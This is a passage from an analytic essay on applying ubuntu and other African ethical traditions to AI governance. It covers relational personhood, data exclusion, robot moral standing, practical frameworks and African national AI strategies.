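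This point about trust is the most convincing part of the argument, because it explains how a biased system can do more damage than a biased judge. The claim about origins is harder to establish. Judges' biased sentences are enough to explain a biased sentencing tool, whatever the judges thought about personhood. Mhlambi also told Stanford HAI that colonisation "was about capitalism" and that racism arose to justify greed. If so, ideas about rationality may have been more an excuse for exploitation than its cause, and a company with the same motives could use ubuntu as its excuse instead.

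Mhlambi bases personhood on relationships rather than rationality. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) describes the harms of automated decisions as "in essence violations of ubuntu's relational personhood". Connor Wright's *Research summary* (2020) for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that, for Mhlambi, personhood is something people have to maintain. They can lose it by harming social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and they can regain it. On this view, predictive policing is wrong partly because it reduces people to data points and treats them as separate from their communities.

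Mhlambi replaces one test of personhood that people can fail with another, which is a little awkward. His defenders can say that ubuntu judges people by their conduct and lets them recover, whereas colonial rulers excluded whole peoples from birth. But a community can also judge conduct unfairly. Metz's principle is safer here, because someone who behaves badly still has the capacity to relate to others.

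Mhlambi's proposals for governance are mostly about who makes the decisions. He told BU Today that developers should involve communities in building AI, that more people should have the skills to build it, and that companies should choose people over profit. He also wants scrutiny of who gets venture capital. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), he accepts that seeking fairness and consensus is "always going to be slow". He thinks better data would not be enough, because designers would still choose which problems to solve and investors would still choose which systems to fund. Speaking to Stanford HAI, he praised Masakhane, a group of African researchers who build tools for African languages, and raised the possibility of breaking up large companies or even shutting them out of Africa. Most of these proposals do not depend on ubuntu, and a European socialist could support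 them too.

### Relational autonomy

Mhlambi's work with Simona Tiribelli, a philosopher at the University of Macerata in Italy, relies more on relational ideas. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), they criticise the principle of autonomy found in many AI guidelines. They say it is based on a mainly liberal idea of autonomy as rational self-determination, and so misses many of the ways AI can undermine people's control over their lives, especially where colonialism has left them vulnerable. They propose relational autonomy instead, the view that social relations form and sustain people's capacity to govern their own lives.

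Tiribelli explains in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* that it is wrong to look only at rational choice, because oppression may already have tainted the options people choose from or the judgment they use to choose. Suppose that no bank will lend to a market trader in Nairobi, so she agrees to let a loan app copy her phone contacts. On a simple consent model, she has exercised her autonomy if she understood the terms. On a relational view, it also matters that she had nowhere else to borrow. The people in her contacts never agreed to this, and the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) makes the related point that data affects people other than the individual who consents.

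The idea also changes what counts as fixing bias. Tiribelli discusses a system that many American hospitals used to decide who should get special care. It treated past medical spending as a sign of need, which put black patients at a disadvantage because their spending had historically been lower. She is wary of fixes that only equalise a system's results between groups, and would rather use AI to find out which unequal relationships produced the bias. It would be better to do both, since patients who need care now cannot wait for that investigation.

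Relational autonomy carries its own risk, because if oppression can distort choices, someone has to decide which choices are distorted, and that person may be wrong or have something to gain. Tiribelli finds the idea in feminist ethics and Western communitarianism as well as in African thought. Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, extends the critique to Indigenous ideas of personhood.

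Mhlambi shares Okyere-Manu's belief that imported technology can carry foreign values, but he draws on colonial history to attack the Western idea of the person and the concentration of wealth behind the technology. He wants to change who builds, funds and owns the platforms. Okyere-Manu, who argues from the norms of African communities, joins Morgan in asking users to behave better on existing platforms.

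### Gwagwa on exclusion and shared principles

Gwagwa is the most willing of the three to work with existing guidelines. In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) define inclusion as improving the terms on which people take part in society. By that standard, sub-Saharan Africa is poorly included in AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo supplies cobalt for computer hardware and Africans supply data, but the wealth goes mainly to the countries and corporations that develop AI. African faces and languages are also scarce in training data, so facial recognition and other systems may work badly for Africans.

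Gwagwa and colleagues also describe exclusion within African countries, and sort the people affected into three groups. The "uncounted", who might include a herder with no identity papers, are in no database. The "unaccounted" appear only partly, perhaps because they can rarely afford to go online. The "discounted" are in the databases, but companies and governments ignore them because they are too poor to be of interest.

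The distinction is useful because the groups need different remedies. Better data could help the uncounted and the unaccounted, but not the discounted, whose poverty is already on record. Mhlambi therefore goes too far when he says that having more data "doesn't solve anything". The distinction also spreads the blame, since an African bank or ministry can discount poor people as easily as a foreign company can.

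Gwagwa and colleagues accept Jobin and colleagues' finding that AI ethics guidelines agree on several principles but disagree about how to apply them. They argue that ubuntu should reinforce these universal principles rather than replace them. In their view, ubuntu can connect abstract principles to local contexts by supplying the virtues, procedures and outcomes needed to put the principles into practice. They also think it can help reconcile conflicting cultural values, because it involves looking for a common humanity and resembles the golden rule found in many cultures.

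Autonomy is their clearest example. Respect for an individual's decision may clash with communal decision-making, so they look for common ground in the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe's account of relational autonomy. On this account, the community helps or guides people to choose the goods they need for their own life plans. In the case of the loan app, neighbours who helped the trader find a cheaper loan would give her more control over her life. If they pressured her not to borrow at all, she would have less control, though they might call it guidance. Gwagwa and colleagues need a rule for telling such pressure from help, but they do not offer one.

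They treat justice in a similar way. They note that a European framework, AI4People, already includes using AI to correct past wrongs and sharing AI's benefits fairly. But they say it lacks guidance on how to include the peoples whose resources powered earlier industrial revolutions. Asking for that guidance is reasonable and doesn't require changing the European principle.

But Gwagwa and colleagues also write that the search for universal principles is "neither healthy nor efficient" while billions of people have no part in framing them. The two positions are compatible if the problem is who frames the principles, but then Africans would have to be free to change them, not just how they are applied. Gwagwa and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss the objection that Africa is not homogeneous, which they attribute to a "neoliberal divisive agenda". Even if some people raise this objection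 to divide Africans, a Ghanaian regulator still has to know whether a southern African idea fits Ghana.

Gwagwa and colleagues cite both Metz and Mhlambi as allies, but the three differ on universal ethics. Metz hopes an African theory can persuade people everywhere, while Gwagwa and colleagues want ubuntu to help carry out principles that many countries already share. According to Wright (2022), in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, Mhlambi sees no need for a universal system and thinks many viewpoints can coexist. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework*, a later proposal, builds on Gwagwa and colleagues but focuses more on how countries that start at a disadvantage can develop lasting capabilities of their own.

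Gwagwa agrees with Okyere-Manu that outsiders have imposed unsuitable values on Africa and that Africans should define their own. But he criticizes the unequal terms of the global debate, whereas she criticizes the poor fit between particular technologies and African life. He also draws on policy and development research more than on custom. Okyere-Manu wants Africans to judge the technologies that arrive by African ethics, and Gwagwa wants them to help write and apply the shared rules before those technologies arrive.

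## Whether ubuntu can guide AI design and policy

Metz, Mhlambi and Gwagwa assume that African ethics can offer useful guidance to the people who design and regulate AI. Critics doubt that ubuntu is definite enough to guide anyone, that it represents the ethics of a whole continent, and that adopting it would change who controls the technology.

### The charge of vagueness

Kinfe Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, accepts that designers can build values into technology, but only if they know what a value requires. He says a developer can't work out what to change in a program from the ubuntu maxim "a person is a person through other persons". He finds the longer description by Gwagwa and his co-authors, "solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus", just as generic. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an intergovernmental body, asked states to consider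 African values when they regulate AI. The values it listed included ubuntu, a "communitarian ethos" and freedom from racial discrimination. Yilma objects that ubuntu is already a communitarian ethos, and that freedom from discrimination is a universal principle.

Yilma complains that nobody has turned ubuntu into particular tests, as researchers have done with fairness. A defender of ubuntu could answer that fairness is vague too and engineers still work with it, but they can do so because they have tests, such as whether a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A developer may still choose the wrong test. Yilma does not think it is impossible to develop tests for ubuntu, and he ends by asking scholars and policymakers to do it.

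The University of Cape Town essay *Beyond a buzzword*, first published on the blog Afrika Techno Policy, describes how this gap appears in published articles. A typical article sets out a problem such as bias or data colonialism, introduces ubuntu as the alternative to Western individualism, and praises care and solidarity, but doesn't explain what a regulator or company should do differently. The essayist sees exceptions in work on privacy and the environment, where ubuntu changes what counts as the harm. For example, companies may put data operations and electronic waste sites in Africa because regulation there is weak. A lawyer would call that a compliance failure, but under ubuntu it also breaks a duty that regions and generations owe each other. The essayist still criticizes this work for offering too little detail on procedure.

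### Robots as a test case

Scholars have applied ubuntu to robots in enough detail to show whether it gives definite answers. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022), Jecker, Atuire and Martin Odei Ajei ask which robots would count as persons, using cases from two novels.

In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is the loyal, kind companion of a sick girl called Josie, whose family comes to depend on Klara. In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, Adam is brilliant, conscious and morally strict. He discovers that his owner's girlfriend once lied in court to convict a man who had raped her friend. He reports her, and she goes to prison. He also gives the couple's money to charity, and his owner smashes Adam's head with a hammer.

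| | Ubuntu, as Jecker and Atuire read it | Kantian ethics | Utilitarian ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes someone a person | Communing with others and showing social virtues | Sentience, rationality and moral reasoning | Sentience |
| Klara | A person | Unclear | Unclear |
| Adam | Not a person | A person | A person |

These verdicts are definite, and they differ from the Western ones. Jecker and Atuire also argue that someone who can save only Klara or Josie should save Josie, other things being equal. They would say the same of an imaginary "Klara-Q+", who relates to people better than any human could. They make an exception for someone like Hitler, and would save Klara instead.

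Jecker and Atuire's rule about Klara-Q+ fits badly with the rest of their theory. If a being's moral standing comes from its ability to relate to people, a robot that relates to them better than Josie does should rank above her. They reply that humans judge from a human standpoint. That explains why people would save Josie, but it makes being human matter in its own right, which their account of personhood was supposed to avoid.

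Cindy Friedman, of Utrecht University, also starts from ubuntu but is much more worried about robots. Friedman (2022) argues in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* that under ubuntu people have a duty to become "fully human", meaning morally good, and can do so only through relationships marked by equality, reciprocity and solidarity. A humanoid robot can imitate affection but doesn't feel it. Someone who spends their evenings with a robot partner therefore doesn't develop morally through that relationship, and has less time for the people who could help them do so. This argument gives a reason for Ugar's worry that sex robots may draw their users away from other people.

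Jecker and Atuire ask what people might owe to a fictional robot, while Friedman asks what the humanoid robots of 2022 do to their owners. They also disagree about whether caring requires feeling. Jecker and Atuire say that sentience may enhance personhood but is not essential to it, and they cite research on care robots in which expressive behaviour matters more than inner states. Friedman considers behaviour without feeling to be only simulated reciprocity. Better conversation would not change her mind, because a machine could talk more fluently about love and still feel none. Both sides can quote the saying about persons, so it does not settle the disagreement.

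Ubuntu can still be useful despite this disagreement. Kantians disagree about robots too, and Jecker and Atuire agree with Friedman on most of what a designer would need to know. They accept that robots can damage human relationships, blame this partly on companies that design for profit, and want robots that strengthen communities. Friedman allows that a robot may help people connect. She mentions Kaspar, a robot intended to help autistic children interact with other people, and a study in which robots got residents of a community for older adults talking to one another. A care home could apply this quite easily, without first deciding whether a robot is a person. For example, it could choose a robot that brings residents into the common room over one that keeps each of them company in bed.

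### A feminist objection

Ubuntu can also lead to a definite conclusion that is wrong. In work described in the University of Cape Town essay, Mensah and van Wynsberghe argue from African feminism that patriarchal readings of ubuntu may keep women marginalized. They point out that the mines and electronic waste sites in AI's supply chain often displace or harm women who farm and care for families in rural areas.

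Suppose a mining company wants land near a village, and the male elders agree to sell after long and courteous discussion. If ubuntu means harmony and consensus, the sale looks acceptable, though the women who grew food on the land may disagree. On the feminist reading, the consensus counts for little because the people with the most to lose had no say in it, and the company and the elders owe them repair.

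This reading is better, but it depends on a judgment about unequal power that is not part of the meaning of "harmony". Mensah and van Wynsberghe could reply, plausibly, that men who ignore women are not relating to them well, so the correction comes from within ubuntu. If so, appealing to ubuntu cannot settle what a community should do, because people first have to argue about what they mean by ubuntu.

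### Attempts at practical guidance

The most thorough reply to the charge of vagueness draws on more than ubuntu. Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025), in *African Data Ethics*, collected 50 documents on African philosophy, AI ethics and related fields. Barrett marked passages that expressed an African ethical principle relevant to data science and grouped them into themes. The result was six major principles:

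- challenge power asymmetries
- assert data self-determination
- invest in local data institutions and infrastructures
- utilise communalist practices
- centre communities on the margins
- uphold the common good

Barrett and colleagues list 19 minor principles under these, each with a recommended practice. To protect people's control over data, for example, they suggest data trusts and community data management. They also say that a decision counts as a consensus only if it is the group's dominant view, serves the common good and fits the morals of each party. A project team could check its decisions against these conditions, which it could not do with the word "harmony" alone.

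Barrett and colleagues then compared their principles with seven other frameworks, including ones from feminists, Muslim data scientists and Indigenous communities in North America. No other framework covered more than 13 of the 19 minor principles (68%). Because the African list was the checklist, the comparison shows what the other frameworks lack but not what the African one lacks. It is therefore limited evidence that African data ethics is distinctive, since any group that compared other frameworks against its own list would probably look distinctive.

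Only two principles appear in all the frameworks, and one of them, designing by community-engaged consensus, is about as close to ubuntu as the list gets. The one African principle that no other framework mentions is attention to remote and rural communities. Barrett and colleagues attribute it to the large share of Africans who live in such places and to their needs. So the clearest African contribution in the comparison may come more from African circumstances than from African moral theory.

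Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a systematic review and that they have yet to evaluate it with African practitioners. Most of them are also not directly involved in the technology groups or disciplines whose documents they studied. They answer the common complaint that frameworks are hard to put into practice by saying that writing one is itself a practical step. It is a step, but programmers will also want guidance on how to apply the framework in their work.

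In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue that the European Union's "Trustworthy AI" framework treats trust as a property that a system has once it meets certain standards. In the African relational ethics they draw on, trust is a moral relationship between people, which takes time and puts obligations on both sides. They propose applying four principles at each stage of ordinary software development: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", which means explaining openly what a system is for and why its makers built it that way.

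Their main example is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics:

1. **Requirements:** Patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers agree on the goal, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions.
2. **Data:** Communities and clinicians help decide which records to use, and patients can refuse reuse of their data without penalty.
3. **Design:** Clinicians and patients help design the explanations that the system gives.
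4. **Evaluation:** The group sets the measures of success, and testers look for ways that someone could use the advice to coerce a patient.
5. **Deployment:** The hospital publishes failure rates. If an update makes the advice worse, the developers restore the previous version, and those responsible for any harm admit it and repair it.

This proposal seems specific enough to answer Yilma's charge of vagueness, but it is less clear how much of it comes from ubuntu. Developers who have never heard of ubuntu also hold workshops with users, and Amugongo and colleagues take design publicity from existing work on algorithmic transparency. They grant that their principles may overlap with others, but say theirs differ in emphasizing long relationships.

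Their example from education is a better test of ubuntu. They say that the goal of an AI tutor must not be to replace teachers, because education is a shared journey and removing the teacher isolates the child. Someone who cared only about exam results might well disagree. Their argument is harder to apply to a village school that has no maths teacher.

Amugongo and colleagues have not tried their approach in a hospital or school, and they offer no way to measure trust. They respond to the charge of ambiguity with one sentence calling for clear steps guided by experts. Their five stages begin to provide those steps, but don't cover what happens when patients and clinicians still disagree after the workshop.

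### Whether one ethic can speak for Africa

Yilma also doubts that ubuntu represents as much of Africa as its supporters need it to. The African Union has 55 members, and even Gwagwa and Mhlambi place ubuntu mainly in the south of the continent. Metz's definition of African ethics leaves out about a dozen northern countries. Yilma thinks ubuntu's hold is weak even in South Africa. The 1993 interim constitution mentioned it, but the present one does not. He cites research that found it played no significant role in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, and he points to attacks on African migrants.

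The attacks are weaker evidence than he suggests, because people often fail to live up to their values. Nobody concludes from European wars that Europe lacks a tradition of human rights. The geographical point is stronger, especially for North Africa.

One answer is to work from local traditions instead. When a Ga family in Accra has a baby, the community welcomes the child with a long prayer at a ceremony called *kpodziemɔ*, or "outdooring". Ammah, Lütge and colleagues (2024), in *AI4people*, treat AI as a similar newcomer and compare the prayer with the five principles of the European framework AI4People. They find a high degree of overlap. "May our seats be thick" is a wish for a growing and prosperous community, so they match it with the principle that AI should do good. They match "May it respect the world" with avoiding harm, and "may our circle be intact" with justice.

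The conflict is over autonomy. AI4People gives individuals a right to make their own decisions, whereas the Ga, on this account, decide jointly or ask their kinsmen for guidance. This disagreement, here in a West African source, is the same one van Norren found between ubuntu and UNESCO's preparatory study.

The matching is loose, which makes the result less impressive. Ammah and colleagues use a single line from a prayer for a baby, about kinsmen being able to provide for the child, as evidence on avoiding harm, on explaining how AI works and on joint decision-making. A line used to support three principles doesn't support any of them very firmly, and this one has little bearing on explaining algorithms. Lütge also helped to write AI4People, so the comparison is not a fully independent check on it. Ammah and colleagues call ubuntu "central to the Ga ethos", which makes the Ga a poor example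 of an alternative to it.

Other scholars combine traditions. Jecker and Atuire support their account of ubuntu with ideas from two Ghanaian peoples, citing Akan proverbs and a Bulsa idea that anything in a relationship with a human being deserves some respect. Barrett and colleagues mention Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Ethiopian concepts, and say that non-African writers tend to overlook philosophies other than ubuntu. Yilma wants African AI ethics to be a plural set of values.

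Pluralism resolves the complaint about geography, but it makes vagueness harder to avoid. The Akan, the Ga and the Zulu share a broad belief that people flourish through one another, but the more peoples a principle has to cover, the less guidance it can give on a particular hospital or loan app. A rule that Ga elders and patients worked out for one clinic in Accra could be exact, but it would have no special authority in Kigali. A continental text should probably state the broad belief, require local consultation, and leave the exact rules to the people who will live with them.

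### Ubuntu in African AI policies

If ubuntu were as important to Africans as the literature suggests, one would expect to find it in their governments' plans. Yilma checked the only five national strategies he could find published in English.

| Country | What the strategy offers on ethics | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius (2018) | Asks for a code of ethics but does not outline one | Absent |
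| Egypt (2019) | No framework at first; a charter in 2023 added five principles common in Western guidelines | Absent |
| Ghana (2022) | Plans to circulate guidance, including the OECD's and UNESCO's | Absent |
| Benin (2023) | Lists concepts such as people, the planet, peace and solidarity | Indirect, in Yilma's reading |
| Rwanda (2023) | Promises practical guidelines | Absent |

Even the trace in Benin's strategy is doubtful. Its list begins with people, the planet, prosperity and peace, which are also four of the five headings in the preamble to the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. The drafters may have taken them from there.

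The sample covers only five countries, while Barrett and colleagues put the number of African countries with national AI strategies at 14. A bigger problem is that none of the five is on the southern African mainland, where ubuntu is best established, so ubuntu's absence is not very surprising. Yilma also has some evidence from the south. South Africa led work on a continental blueprint for AI in 2021, with German funding, and he found no ubuntu in the blueprint either.

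The African Union's Executive Council, made up of foreign ministers, adopted the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy calls for ethical guidelines that respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality", and sets a goal of having AI ethics guidelines adapted to the African context by 2030. Yilma concludes that Benin's is the only strategy to mention or imply ubuntu, but his own quotations from the African Union text contradict this.

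Yilma tries to minimize the problem by arguing that to "respect" a value is only to refrain from harming it, so the strategy treats AI as a threat to ubuntu and doesn't use ubuntu to shape AI. This reading is strained, because people who say that a company must respect human rights usually expect it to do something. He is more convincing when he says that the strategy never explains what respecting ubuntu would involve. An earlier white paper from the African Union's development agency had aimed to define African AI ethics, but the strategy postponed that work. An April 2025 draft study for the African Commission similarly called on African states and other stakeholders to identify the values themselves.

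A government could also use the strategy's phrase "collective community over individuality" to defend watching its citizens. Barrett and colleagues report that African governments have shut down the internet, and that Ethiopia, Uganda and Zimbabwe have used Chinese technology for surveillance. They therefore call for challenges to power inside African countries as well as to colonial power. The African Union's short definition of ubuntu doesn't mention such challenges.

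### Values and ownership

Isaac Wiafe, a professor of information technology at the University of Ghana, focused on capacity in his inaugural lecture, "Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana". According to the University of Ghana's *AI Must Serve Ghana’s Development rather than Deepen Digital Dependence*, he argued in July 2026 that the country has repeatedly adopted digital technologies without benefiting fully from them. To avoid repeating this with AI, he wants Ghana to invest in its own data, skilled people, shared computing facilities and university research.

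Wiafe also described research on Ghana's informal economy, including minibus drivers, hairdressers, food vendors and mobile money operators. Many had heard of AI, but very few understood how it could help their businesses. A statement of values would do little for them, and a better model would not always be enough either. Wiafe gave the example of Ghana's floods, where AI can predict the risk, but the prediction saves lives only if officials act on it and residents change what they do.

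Wiafe sees capacity and culture as compatible and wants countries to build systems rooted in their own languages and cultures. Barrett and colleagues also link the two, and two of their six principles are about self-determination and local infrastructure. They disagree with Wiafe over which should come first. Wiafe has the better case, because African ministers have already endorsed ubuntu in a continental strategy, and this did not give Africans any data centres.

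The antibiotic system shows why ownership matters even to someone who cares mainly about values. Amugongo and colleagues say that the previous version should be restored if an update makes the advice worse. A hospital in Accra could do that the same afternoon if it ran its own model. If it rented access to a model from a company abroad, it would have to ask the company, which might already have withdrawn the old version. Even if the patients and doctors had agreed on everything in their workshop, they might then be unable to carry it out.

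But a hospital that owns its model can also ignore its patients. It might skip the workshop, hide the failure rates and use patients' records as it likes, and local ownership would not make this any better for them. Wiafe's investments would give Ghanaians the power to decide how AI affects them, but they would still need to argue about how to use that power.
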